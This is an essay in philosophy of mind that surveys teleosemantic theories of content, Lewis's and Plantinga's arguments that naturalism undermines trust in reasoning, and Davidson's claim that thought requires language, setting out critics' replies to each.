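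Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to argue against Millikan's choice. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them respond to red. These kimu enjoy the experience, and they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state represents that few snorf are nearby. Yet these kimu would run towards a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts this consequence of her theory. She points out that a state need not represent what triggers it, since no animal can see that a plant is nutritious.

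I don't expect a single case to decide this, and Neander's theory has a gap of its own. She offers it only for perception, where things in the world cause the states that represent them, so it doesn't explain how we can think about tomorrow, which can't have caused our thoughts about it. *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026) raises problems for using neuroscience to choose between Neander's theory and a newer one by Nicholas Shea. This method would favor the theory that agrees with the meanings that scientists find it useful to assign to brain states.

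Another possibility is that there is no fact about exactly what a frog's signal represents. Dennett and, more recently, Karl Bergman have argued that this indeterminacy does no harm. This seems reasonable for frogs, because as far as we know, nothing a frog does depends on the difference between a fly and a small dark thing. A person who sees a speck on the ceiling, however, can wonder whether it is a fly or a nail, and fetch a chair to find out. The indeterminacy would only be serious if it also applied to the person's thoughts, and Bergman argues that there are good reasons to think it does not.

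### A creature made by lightning

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined an accidental collision of particles producing an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman would talk as Davidson did and recognise Davidson's friends. But Swampman has no ancestors and no past, so selection has never shaped any part of him for a function. Standard teleosemantics therefore implies something most people find hard to believe, that his brain states are not about anything and that he is neither right nor wrong when he says "It's raining".

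Millikan and Neander reply that the reaction is natural but mistaken. Before chemists discovered that water is H2O, it was natural to think that any clear, drinkable liquid that filled rivers was water. Chemistry showed that a liquid could have all those features and not be water. Similarly, we recognise thoughts by what they make people do, but their underlying nature may depend on their history. The comparison is imperfect because the structure of H2O explains why water flows and freezes, whereas Davidson's ancestry does not explain why he reaches for an umbrella in a way that distinguishes him from Swampman, who would reach for one too.

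David Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. He can therefore admit that Swampman would have thoughts. Peter Schulte objects that if something could have meaning without a history of selection, then having such a history can't be what meaning *is*. Others, such as Bence Nanay and Gualtiero Piccinini, keep the idea of function but tie it more closely to what helps an organism now. On Nanay's version, Swampman's states can have content as soon as he exists.

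Swampman is a harder case for the historical theory if he has experiences, as many philosophers think an exact physical copy must. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, which looks like a state that is about something. Neander and Papineau both answer that a creature could have experiences without genuine intentionality.

Swampman gives little support to the view that human meaning is an exception to natural causes. If he has thoughts, he has them because of how his particles are arranged. Anyone who insists that he means something by "It's raining" is rejecting the idea that meaning depends on history, and has conceded that a purely physical process could make a thinker in an instant.

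Ordinary human concepts may be a bigger problem for teleosemantics. Selection could hardly have favoured some of our ancestors for noticing quarks, since quarks are everywhere, and it had no opportunity to favour thoughts about democracy. The encyclopedia calls this the weightiest objection to the theory. Millikan answers with the example of an octopus, which changes its skin to match its surroundings. Selection favoured the mechanisms that do this, so when they produce a pattern for a seabed that no octopus has ever visited, the pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus. In the same way, selection may have favoured mechanisms for learning to recognise new things, and what they learn would get its function from theirs. This is a sensible way to extend the theory to a new face or a new kind of animal, but nobody has yet shown in detail how it would explain thoughts about democracy.

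### Competence without comprehension

A frog's signal may mean *food*, but few people would say the frog understands this. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that teleological theories are not usually theories of how we grasp or understand meanings. Dennett tried to explain understanding as well as meaning.

Daniel Dennett called what evolution produces *competence without comprehension*, the ability to do something well without knowing why it works. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compared a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, the Sagrada Família, which it happens to resemble. Gaudí planned the church before it was built, but no termite has a plan of the mound. Each termite responds to what it meets nearby, and the mound results. There are reasons why the mound is a good design, and a biologist can state them, but nobody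 had them in mind when the mound was built.

Dennett then turned to Gaudí, whose brain consisted of cells that knew no more about churches than termites know about mounds. If Gaudí understood architecture, his understanding must somehow have come from the activity of parts that understood nothing. The alternative is that some part of his brain understood for him, like the little observer that Lyon and Keijzer blame on introspection, but then we would have to explain how that part understood. So Dennett concluded that comprehension comes in degrees and is made of competences that each lack comprehension.

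Signalling games provide a small example of this. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes a game with four possible states and two senders. One sender can tell only whether the state is among the first two or the last two, and the other only whether the state's number is odd or even. If the first signals "one of the first two" and the second signals "even", a receiver that responds correctly does what suits state 2, in effect drawing a conclusion from two premises. Selection can, but need not, produce this arrangement, and neither the senders nor the receiver need to have the concept of a premise.

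A person who understands something can do much more than that receiver. The woman who burnt her hand knows that the stove is hot, so she can work out that a plastic bowl will melt on it and tell her son why he should keep away. If the ring turns out to be cold and the pan hot, she changes her mind. A scientist could try to explain each of these competences without mentioning understanding. Dennett claims that once we have explained enough of them, and how they work together, we have explained her understanding. A critic could reply that they are only signs of understanding. I think Dennett's position is stronger, at least until the critic can say what someone with all these abilities would still fail to understand. Whether such a person would feel anything is a separate question, which this argument does not settle.

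How the competences combine is less clear. Dennett mainly credited language and culture. Over many generations, people accumulated words and other tools for thinking, which allowed them to plan ahead as Gaudí did. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* objects that Dennett's account merely brings back the foresighted designer whom Darwin had removed from biology, while also likening the designer's brain to a termite colony. The two descriptions are compatible if the colony as a whole can have foresight. But we would still need to explain what words add to the colony, and saying that they make us intelligent designers doesn't explain how they do so.

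Dennett's account of belief has a similar difficulty. He held that a creature has beliefs if we can predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent, a strategy he called the intentional stance. *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* points out that we then need to explain what it is to adopt the stance. If adopting it means believing that the creature has beliefs, we have explained belief by assuming a believer, which the methodological claim rules out.

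### Information and correctness

Many philosophers accept that evolution can produce useful signals but deny that this is enough for thought, because a thought can be correct or incorrect. The lookouts and foragers show why information is not enough. Suppose every lookout uses code A and every forager uses code B. Each whistle then carries perfect information about both the predator and what the forager will do, but the forager always does the wrong thing.

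Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, set out the more general objection, which Tyler Burge, Michael Rescorla, and Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have pressed in various forms. The rings in a tree's trunk carry information about its age. If a tree grows two rings in an odd year, the rings are not mistaken, although a person who counts them may be. Suppose that an inner state accompanies food as reliably as rings accompany years, and that selection favoured it for doing so. The critics say that this gives the state a function, which it can fail to perform, but does not make it a claim that food is present.

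Mann and Pain reply that this misses Millikan's theory, which does not build meaning from correlation. What matters for her is the match between signal and world that explains how the user of the signal has succeeded. Most of a lookout's whistles could be false alarms, and a whistle would still mean "hawk" if it was the hawks that made diving worthwhile. A true signal explains why the forager survives, and a false one explains why it wastes its time in a bush. Mann and Pain complain that Burge and Rescorla never say what else correctness requires. (Whether evolution makes beliefs *mostly* true is a separate question.)

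John Haugeland imagined birds that eat butterflies and live where most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds evolve a detector that makes them avoid yellow butterflies, but an unusual pattern of red and green stripes also sets it off. Butterflies with those stripes are usually edible. Haugeland thought we could not say that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because every normal bird reacts this way and nothing in their biology makes yellow the right answer. But a person in doubt about a colour can look again in better light, use an instrument, or compare the object with another. We expect these tests to agree, and if they don't, we conclude that something has gone wrong.

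Millikan's theory allows for more error here than Haugeland did. The birds avoid butterflies because some are poisonous, so their signal presumably means "poisonous", and the whole species is then wrong about the striped ones. But the birds cannot discover this, and Haugeland thought that thinking about an object requires the ability to find out that one is wrong. Mann and Pain answer that Haugeland never showed that this ability must lie outside biological function. Learning and culture can also create functions, and a commitment to making one's tests agree could be one of them. They are right that Haugeland left this possibility open, but it is not yet an explanation.

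Hutto and Myin think content must not only be true or false but also present things in a particular way. A man may be afraid of his landlord and at ease with the stranger at the bus stop, without realising that they are the same person. His thoughts present that person in two ways, and Hutto and Myin deny that selection could determine which way a state presents something. Mann and Pain answer that Millikan can explain the man's behaviour without treating such ways of presenting things as part of content. Hutto and Myin conclude that simple minds are directed at the world but have no content, and that content begins with social practices. On this view human thought still has natural causes, but the view raises the question of whether a creature without language could think. *Interaction and self-correction* also appeals to social life. It calls for an account, with no unexplained gap, of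 how creatures without thought or language could develop into creatures with both, and suggests that people become able to correct themselves by interacting with one another. One attraction of this suggestion is that people, unlike the birds, have a reason to check their beliefs, because others can disagree with them.

Hegarty (2021) argues in *A Dilemma for Naturalistic Theories of Intentionality* that even a successful theory of representation would leave the mind largely unexplained. Brentano's thesis, named after the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, holds that a state is mental if and only if it has content that it does not borrow from anything else. Words on a page, for example, borrow their content from writers and readers. If the thesis is true, explaining unborrowed content in natural terms would also explain the mental. But natural theories of content apply too widely.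 According to critics, they count even tree rings and saliva as representations. A philosopher who accepts both the thesis and such a theory would have to say that saliva is mental, which Hegarty thinks amounts to giving up the category of the mental. Rejecting the thesis avoids that result, but the philosopher must then find some other natural feature that makes a state mental.

Tree rings are the easier case, at least for Millikan, since trees do not grow them for anything to read. Saliva is harder, because a gland produces it when food is on the way and it prepares the body for a meal, which looks a little like sending a message. Some defenders of teleosemantics therefore add conditions. Schulte requires a sensory system that can register constant features of things under changing conditions, as ours does when we see that a friend walking away is not shrinking. Patrick Butlin requires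 a user with separate processes for producing behaviour and for fitting it to circumstances. De Souza Filho also tries to draw the line more narrowly in *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality*. Hegarty allows that further conditions might help, but says that the need for them shows how little progress naturalists have made.

This criticism is too harsh if the conditions explain something. A system that registers a fly's real size at different distances can guide a tongue in ways that a simple light detector cannot, so there is a reason to draw the line there other than to exclude saliva. The other half of the dilemma is also less serious than it looks. Someone who thinks a burn can hurt without being about anything already has grounds to reject Brentano's thesis, and never expected a theory of meaning to explain the pain.

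## If reasoning has natural causes, can it still be trusted?

Natural selection can produce signals that are true or false, but people also reason. When the woman with the burnt hand works out that a plastic bowl would melt on the stove, she uses one thought to support another and trusts herself to do this well. Some philosophers argue that she would have no right to this trust if her reasoning were just another effect of natural causes. If they are right, their argument seriously undermines the methodological claim, because anyone who defends that claim has to trust their own reasoning.

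### Two meanings of "because"

C. S. Lewis made such an argument in his 1947 book *Miracles* and rewrote it for the 1960 edition. The rewritten chapter, *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, begins by distinguishing two uses of the word "because". We can say that Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster, which gives the cause of his illness. We can also say that he must be ill because he hasn't got up yet. His staying in bed is a ground for believing that he is ill, not the cause of his illness.

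Lewis's naturalist holds that nature is a single system in which earlier events completely explain every later one. Thoughts are events, so they need causes. But a conclusion is worth having only if it follows from a ground, and many thoughts, such as delusions and prejudices, have causes but no grounds. If earlier events in the brain completely explain why someone reached a conclusion, the grounds seem to have played no part.

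Elizabeth Anscombe, then a young philosopher, criticised the original version of Lewis's argument at the Oxford Socratic Club in February 1948. According to Ebadi and Emdadi Masuleh's *Critical Reread of a Debate*, she objected that Lewis had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones, that his argument invited general scepticism, and that he had not distinguished different kinds of "full" explanation. A fever that makes someone see spiders is an irrational cause of belief, while a healthy optic nerve is a non-rational one. *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* (2013) explains her point that some non-rational causes can mislead us without all of them doing so, and that we know about the misleading ones only because we have seen them produce bad beliefs.

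According to *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013), her main criticism was that a belief can have both grounds and causes, without one ruling out the other. Suppose a shopper tells the cashier that her bill is wrong because three yoghurts at 40p and two loaves at 75p come to £2.70, and the bill says £3.20. A neuroscientist might explain the same belief by describing what happened in her brain. These explanations answer different questions, so both can be complete, and her belief can be both caused and justified.

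Lewis accepted much of this. He replaced "irrational" with "non-rational" and dropped the chapter's old title, "The Self-Contradiction of the Naturalist". But he now asked what the grounds for a belief had to do with its occurring. If the shopper's brain would have produced the belief however the sum came out, she deserves no credit for being right. Lewis noticed that one thought doesn't cause another just by being a ground for it, because we never draw all the conclusions that follow from what we think, and often we draw none. So one thought must cause another by being *seen* to be a ground for it. He also held that the truth we see must itself determine what we believe. If something other than the truth fully explains my conclusion, I don't know it, just as I am not hearing anything if a bad cold fully explains the ringing in my ears.

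*Lewis on Naturalism*, a set of lecture notes from Leadership University, breaks the revised argument into steps. If we know anything, our inferences must generally be reasonable. They are not reasonable if having or lacking good grounds has no causal influence on what we infer. According to Lewis, naturalism implies that there is no such influence, so nobody could know that naturalism is true.

Naturalists reject the claim that grounds would have no influence. Pints with Jack (2023) reports one reply, from the philosopher David Kyle Johnson, that if a thought simply is a brain event, an explanation that cites reasons can be an ultimate explanation of what someone thinks. This is not enough by itself, because a thought could be a brain event and still have its effects regardless of what the thought supports. A better test is whether different prices would have changed the shopper's total.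 If the loaves had cost 85p each, she would have reached £2.90, so her grounds made a difference through her eyes and brain.

Cogs and levers completely explain which total an old mechanical adding machine shows, but the total still depends on the numbers someone entered. This is also the problem with Lewis's comparison with hearing. A physiologist can explain hearing completely in physical terms, and the explanation will include the noise outside. Ringing in the ears doesn't count as hearing because its explanation includes no outside noise, not because that explanation is physical or complete.

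A defender of Lewis can fairly reply that an engineer arranged the cogs to add. On the naturalist's view, nobody arranged the shopper's brain, so selection and learning would have to produce its ability to reason, as they produced the ability of the receiver in Skyrms's signalling game to combine two signals into a correct response. Lewis thought this impossible. He argued that selection can improve an animal's responses but never turn them into insights, just as sharper eyes would never amount to knowledge of what light is. He was right that expecting fire after smoke is not yet an inference, since the same sort of training leads people to expect that every swan will be white. But he relied mostly on the difference between expectation and inference to claim that no natural process could lead from one to the other. If comprehension can consist of competences that each lack it, as Dennett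 proposed, that difference does not show that such a process is impossible.

Lewis has a stronger case about axioms. He said he believed that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other because he could see that it must be so, not because he had never seen an exception. The price of a loaf can affect a brain through the eyes, but it is much less obvious how a truth about equality could affect anything.

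### Would evolution favour true beliefs?

Lewis wrote that a conclusion without grounds could be true only by a fluke. One objection, from a 2020 essay published by Internet Infidels, is that its truth need not be a fluke if natural selection shaped the processes that led to it. Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher of religion, has argued for three decades that natural selection does not solve the problem. In *Naturalism vs. Evolution* (2007), he argues against combining evolution with naturalism, which he defines as the view that there is no God or anything like God. He asks how probable it is, given both, that our faculties are reliable and most of our beliefs are true.

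Natural selection favors animals that act in ways that help them survive and reproduce, and Plantinga thinks false beliefs could lead them to act in those ways. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he describes a prehistoric man called Paul who meets a tiger. Paul would like to be eaten, but he thinks this tiger is unlikely to eat him, so he runs off to look for a better one. Or he takes the tiger for a friendly cat, wants to stroke it, and believes that the best way to stroke it is to run away. He survives in both cases. One mistake would not make most of Paul's beliefs false, so Plantinga also suggests that Paul might think all plants and animals are witches. "That witch will eat me" is false if there are no witches, but believing it would save Paul as well as believing "that tiger will eat me" would.

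Plantinga thinks the situation is worse if the content of a belief, meaning what it says about the world, does nothing to cause behaviour. On a materialist view, a belief is a structure of nerve cells, and the electrical impulses from those cells move the muscles. It is hard to see what the content adds. Plantinga puts the chance that content does no work at 0.7, given naturalism and evolution, and the chance that it does some work at 0.3. He then allows a 0.9 chance of reliable faculties if content matters, and 0.2 if it doesn't. The overall probability is

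(0.9 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41

He regards these figures as very rough, and says the probability might instead be called inscrutable, meaning that we cannot tell what it is. He argues that either answer gives the naturalist a *defeater* for (a reason to give up) the belief that human faculties are reliable. If you learn that your thermometer came from a factory whose owner hates technology and makes some instruments badly on purpose, you should stop trusting it, even if you don't know how many are bad. Someone who can't trust their faculties can't trust any belief those faculties produce, including the belief that naturalism and evolution are true. A laboratory test wouldn't help, because they would have to rely on the same faculties to read the report.

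### A thousand beliefs

A materialist may answer that believing a tiger is near is the same thing as having certain nerve cells connected in a certain way, so if the cells cause the running, the belief and its content do too. Plantinga replies that the cells would cause the same running whether the belief was true or false. He therefore gives each belief an even chance of being true and asks how likely a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs is to be right about at least three quarters of them.

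This is the chance of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. With four beliefs, the chance that at least three are true is 5 in 16, or about 31%. The chance that at least 15 of 20 are true is about 2%, and the chance that at least 75 of 100 are true is less than one in a million. For 1,000 beliefs, we count the combinations in which at least 750 are true and divide by the total number of combinations, 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The result is about 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹, which is below Plantinga's figure of 10⁻⁵⁸.

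The calculation is correct, but almost all of its force comes from the word "independent". Real beliefs come from shared mechanisms. If a man's eyes served him well with the last thousand objects, they will probably serve him well with the next. Suppose instead that a single mechanism produces all the creature's beliefs, and that it is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a bad one, which is right 10% of the time. Any one belief, taken alone, still has an even chance of being true:

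(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5

But a good mechanism will produce about 900 true beliefs, and almost always at least 750, while a bad one will produce about 100, and almost always fewer than 750. So the chance that at least three quarters of the beliefs are true is about one half.

So even if each belief is as likely to be false as true, the creature is not almost certain to be unreliable. This does not refute Plantinga's broader claim, and his estimate of 0.41 does not depend on the thousand beliefs. A one-half chance of being reliable is not reassuring, and that figure comes from assuming even odds, not from anything we know about evolution. If only one mechanism in a thousand were good, the chance would be about one in a thousand.

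Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction*, argues that the even chance already assumes what Plantinga set out to prove, so it isn't a neutral starting point for someone who knows nothing. Imagine an animal in a place where half the large creatures it meets are predators. If it forms the belief "predator" for 90% of the predators and 10% of the harmless creatures, the belief is true 90% of the time. For the belief to be true only half the time, the animal would have to form it just as often for harmless creatures as for predators, which would make its mechanism useless as a predator detector. Marques Segundo compares this with hiring a new watchman, giving each of his reports an even chance because he has no record, and then sacking him because a long run of correct reports is so improbable.

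Plantinga could answer that the mechanism responds to predators, since the animal runs away from them, but that this response need not involve a *true belief* about them. The disagreement is therefore about how beliefs get their content and whether that content guides the animal's behavior.

### Useful truths and useful errors

The philosopher Paul Draper imagines finding an alligator in his bath (*In Defense of Sensible Naturalism*, 2007). He admits that he would survive if he mistook it for a beautiful mermaid and also thought that beautiful mermaids were dangerous. But most of the false beliefs he could have would not help, such as that the bath is empty, that the alligator is gentle, or that he is strong enough to wrestle it. Plantinga shows that false beliefs can keep someone alive, but what matters is how often they do. Draper adds that the witch-believers are right about most things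 that matter, since anyone who believes "this witch is a dangerous alligator" also believes that it is dangerous and an alligator.

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, make the related point that selection works only on variants that actually occur. The reason zebras don't have machine guns is that no zebra with one ever existed for selection to favour, not that running away from lions works better than shooting them. Similarly, Plantinga would need some reason to think that creatures with Paul's peculiar combinations of beliefs and desires existed among our ancestors, not just that we can imagine them.

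These replies assume that the content of beliefs guides action. Law (2009), in *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*, describes a species whose members innately follow a faulty rule of inference and conclude that jumping off tall buildings is safe. An odd desire might stop one of them from jumping, but the rule would still lead it to false conclusions in every other part of its life, and it is hard to see how a single set of desires could cancel all the mistakes.

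In a later paper, *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief* (2012), Law drops the assumption. He argues that a belief's content is conceptually tied to behaviour. If a brain state regularly sends thirsty people to the stream, we would hardly call it the belief that the stream is dry. If such ties exist, selection for useful behaviour will tend to favour true beliefs, even if content causes nothing. *Naturalized truth and Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism* (2011) uses teleosemantics to argue similarly that true beliefs tend to be more adaptive, at least when they are simple beliefs about physical objects.

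Plantinga replies to Draper that reliable reasoning is improbable even on Draper's version of naturalism, because the physical properties of the nerve cells would still produce the behaviour. This assumes that a belief's physical properties and its meaning cannot both cause behaviour, but they could. A key opens a lock because of its shape, and also because of the atoms that make up that shape. One could object that shape is obviously a physical property and meaning is not, and a naturalist without a theory of meaning has little reply. Plantinga's argument is therefore strongest against someone who thinks that beliefs have their meanings by accident.

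Selection can also favour error. Suppose a bird hears a rustle, and one rustle in fifty is a snake. Flying off uses 1 unit of energy, and a bite does as much harm as losing 100. A bird that always flies off loses 1 unit per rustle, while a bird that never does loses the equivalent of 2 on average. Selection will favour the bird that always flies off, and if that bird believes "snake" every time, it is wrong 98% of the time. But its false alarms waste energy, so selection can also favour accuracy. A bird that could tell snakes from the wind would lose only one fiftieth of a unit per rustle, so sharper hearing would spread if it arose and did not itself use too much energy. And a bird that could think "that might be a snake" would fly off every time without being wrong.

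So we should expect evolved minds to be reliable about some things and not others. Fitelson and Sober would replace Plantinga's single question about reliability with a separate question for each subject. Psychologists have found that people make systematic mistakes in reasoning. These mistakes are unsurprising if selection shaped our minds for practical problems, but harder to explain if God designed our minds to reflect his own ability to know. Nieminen, Boudry and colleagues, in *Biblical and Theistic Arguments Against the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, add that the God of the Bible sometimes deceives people, so belief in that God does not guarantee reliable faculties either.

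### From a low probability to a doubt

Fitelson and Sober argue that even if Plantinga is right that naturalism and evolution make reliable faculties improbable, naturalists don't have to doubt their faculties. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a full pack is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it doesn't conclude that the pack is faulty. They have other evidence about the pack, and they accept that improbable things happen. Plantinga assumes that naturalists know nothing about their own reliability except what they can infer from evolution, and Fitelson and Sober say that he never defends this assumption.

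This reply is less convincing than it looks. Plantinga imagines taking a drug that destroys most people's ability to form reliable beliefs. Someone who took it could not appeal to other evidence that they are thinking clearly, because the drug might be producing that impression too. Draper concedes that if evolution without God made reliable faculties *improbable*, an informed naturalist could not rationally trust them. He disputes only the claim that the probability is low. He thinks we can't tell what it is, and that an unknown probability is not a reason to give up a belief that was rational to begin with. Similarly, if you already have good reason to trust your thermometer, you should not change your mind after learning a fact about the factory that isn't evidence either way.

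The naturalist's best defence is therefore to show that the probability is not low, or that nobody has given a good reason to think it is. Draper's alligator, Law's link between content and behaviour, and the objection to the even chance all support this defence.

The argument also has a gap at a later step. Someone who gives up the belief that at least 90% of their beliefs are true may still hold that at least half are. Fitelson and Sober point out that doubting the general reliability of one's beliefs does not automatically mean doubting every belief, so Plantinga would need to show that naturalists must doubt even that a fair minority of their beliefs are true. They also attack his preliminary argument that naturalistic evolution is probably false. In *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) admitted an error in that argument but held that it did not affect the main one.

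Even if Plantinga's argument succeeded completely, it would not show that reason lacks natural causes. Plantinga accepts evolution and thinks God could have guided it. A believer may instead hold that God set evolution going and then left it alone. Fitelson and Sober observe that this belief would make reliable faculties exactly as probable as evolution alone does. To raise the probability, God would have to intervene in evolution, for example by causing particular mutations. Plantinga's argument would give us a reason to want such a God, but no evidence that any mutation happened this way.

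### What evolution cannot certify

Thomas Nagel (1997) reaches a similar difficulty without appealing to God. In *Evolutionary Naturalism and the Fear of Religion*, a chapter of *The Last Word*, he accepts that evolution may explain how we came to reason. He has in mind the philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal that the facts shaped our sense of what is obvious. If creatures who found certain true connections self-evident left more offspring than those who had to work them out, their descendants would find them self-evident too. This partly answers Lewis's question about axioms. A truth about equality need not act on anyone's brain, because our ancestors lived among sticks, stones and rivals that conformed to it.

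But Nozick's story explains why something seems obvious, and what seems obvious can be false. Euclid's geometry seemed self-evident for about two thousand years, until physicists found that real space departs slightly from it. Nagel's main point is that we can't use evolution to determine which of the thoughts that seem obvious to us are true. We have to reason from evidence about fossils and genes to believe the evolutionary story in the first place. If we did not already trust our reasoning, we would have no reason to accept the story, so the story cannot justify that trust. Lewis had made much the same objection to naturalists who argue that our ways of thinking must be true because they are useful, since that argument is itself an inference and depends on the reasoning it is meant to justify.

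An account of reasoning's natural causes can undermine trust in it only so far, because any argument against logic has to use logic. People can learn to distrust their eyes because they have another way to check what they see, such as running a hand along a stick that looks bent in water. Fitelson and Sober conclude that neither naturalists nor believers in God can defend their reasoning against someone who doubts all of it at once. A believer who says that God would not deceive us, for example, has to use reasoning to reach that conclusion.

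Although we can't justify all our reasoning from outside, we can correct particular pieces of it. In 1879 the English barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. A successful proof came only in 1976. This kind of correction requires people to write down their steps so that others can check them and object, which they can do even if everything in their brains has natural causes.

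Checking of this kind can make a group far more reliable than its members. Suppose two clerks each get one sum in ten wrong, and each mistake is equally likely to be any of ten wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right 81% of the time, and they will give the same wrong answer 0.1% of the time. When they agree, they are right in 810 cases out of 811. This works only if the clerks are fairly accurate to begin with, and it won't catch a bias they share. Checking helps explain how minds that evolved to avoid predators could come to do advanced mathematics. Plantinga points out that almost nobody needs to prove Gödel's theorems in order to survive and reproduce. Selection did not have to favour that skill if the inferences that help people avoid predators also work in logic, and people have learned to check long chains of them.

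Nagel would deny that agreement makes a sum correct, and he seems to be right. If everyone agreed that seven and five made thirteen, everyone would be wrong. The case for trusting the two clerks also depended on arithmetic. We can learn from shared practice which of our inferences to give up, but we judge the practice by standards we already accept.

None of this conflicts with the methodological claim, which requires that reasoning have natural causes but not that those causes justify it. A historian can explain how Kempe came to study maps without settling whether his proof works. Nagel went further in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). According to Law & Liberty, he proposed teleological laws, by which matter tends towards certain outcomes, such as the appearance of consciousness, although nobody intends them. He wanted an explanation in which rational creatures did not appear by accident. But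 our inability to justify logic by appealing to evolution gives no support to such laws, because we could not justify it by appealing to them either. We would have to rely on reasoning to establish them, just as we do with natural selection. If they existed, they would be laws of nature, so reason would still have natural causes, though of a kind that biologists have so far not needed to assume.

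## Can a creature without language think or act for reasons?

Heawood could find the mistake in Kempe's proof because Kempe had written out his reasoning. A dog cannot write out its reasoning or listen to an objection. Some philosophers conclude that it does not reason, because they hold that thought requires language. If they are right, the animal minds that Darwin placed just below ours contain no thoughts, and natural causes had to produce thinkers from creatures that had never thought.

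### The dog at the foot of the oak

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story about a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks up at the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm saw nothing wrong with saying so.

Donald Davidson doubted that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person can believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, but Davidson saw no sense in asking which of these the dog believes. He also doubted that a dog could think of anything as a tree. Someone with beliefs about trees will also believe, for example, that they grow, burn or have leaves. No particular belief of this kind is essential, but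 a creature with none of them would not be thinking about trees.

Philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes and intentions *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude to something a whole sentence can state, such as that the cat is up the oak. Davidson called them all thoughts, and for him a rational creature is one that has them, however foolish they are. He admitted that the oak example suggests only that there probably can't be *much* thought without language.

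Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, thinks that even if thoughts and sentences both have definite contents, it does not follow that thought needs language. That would follow only if nothing other than language could have definite contents. Fodor, for instance, held that brains think in an inner code. An animal could have such a code without being able to speak.

### From belief to language in three steps

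Davidson's main argument, as Roskies reconstructs it, has three steps.

1. A creature that has thoughts of any kind has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.

It follows that a creature that has thoughts has language.

The first step is plausible, since nobody can hope or fear that the cat went up the oak without believing a good deal about cats and trees. The second is much less obvious. Davidson defended it with an example in which he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. A loud bang could startle him even if he had no beliefs, but to be *surprised* about the coin he must notice that what he believed differs from what he now finds, and conclude that his earlier belief was false. Davidson thought that any creature with a stock of beliefs must be open to surprises of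 this kind, and must therefore understand that a belief can be true or false and that the world does not depend on what anyone believes.

For the third step, Davidson had to explain how a creature could come to understand this. By analogy, if he were bolted to the ground, he could see in which direction an object lay, but he would need a second sighting from somewhere else to work out how far away it was. He thought we get the idea of an objective world in a similar way, by comparing our own responses to a thing with another person's, and he called this *triangulation*. If two people disagree about whether a bird is a cormorant, each has a use for the idea of being wrong. Monkeys that run from a snake when they hear another monkey's alarm call also form a triangle with that monkey and the snake, but Davidson held that without language they cannot use it to judge that a response was mistaken.

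He put the word "argument" in quotation marks when describing this reasoning. He admitted that he did not know how to show that language is the only way to acquire the idea of truth, and said only that he could not think of another.

### What is a concept of belief?

Roskies objects that "concept of belief" can mean several things, and that the argument fails on every one of them.

On the most demanding reading, a creature has the concept of belief only if it understands that others can have false beliefs. Psychologists test for this by having a child watch a puppet put a ball in a basket and leave. Someone then moves the ball to a box, and the child is asked where the puppet will look for it. Most children under four say the box. Yet children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so they have beliefs, and the second step is false. Some psychologists think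 that infants of fifteen months already expect people to act on false beliefs, because they look longer when an actor doesn't act on one. Attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results. But if the findings are right, the third step is false, because infants of that age have very little language.

On the least demanding reading, the creature needs only to grasp that things may not be as it takes them to be. This seems closest to Davidson's remarks about surprise. In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, and then added a second toy. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations. Roskies concludes that surprise does not depend on language.

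An intermediate reading requires the ability to attribute states of mind to others. Low-ranking chimpanzees will go for food when a dominant rival cannot see it, which suggests that they can keep track of what others see. There is less evidence that any animal attributes *beliefs* to others, and doing so may require language. But Roskies finds no argument in Davidson that a creature must be able to attribute beliefs to others before it can have beliefs itself.

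| Meaning of "concept of belief" | Must every believer have it? | Does it take language? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding that others can have false beliefs | No, since two-year-olds have beliefs | Perhaps |
| Attributing beliefs to others in a simpler way | Davidson gives no reason to think so | Perhaps |
| Attributing states such as seeing to others | Perhaps | No |
| Grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be | Plausibly | No |

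Davidson needs a "yes" in both columns of the same row. His argument sounds convincing if we apply the second step to the bottom row and the third step to the top row, but then the two steps are about different things and the conclusion does not follow.

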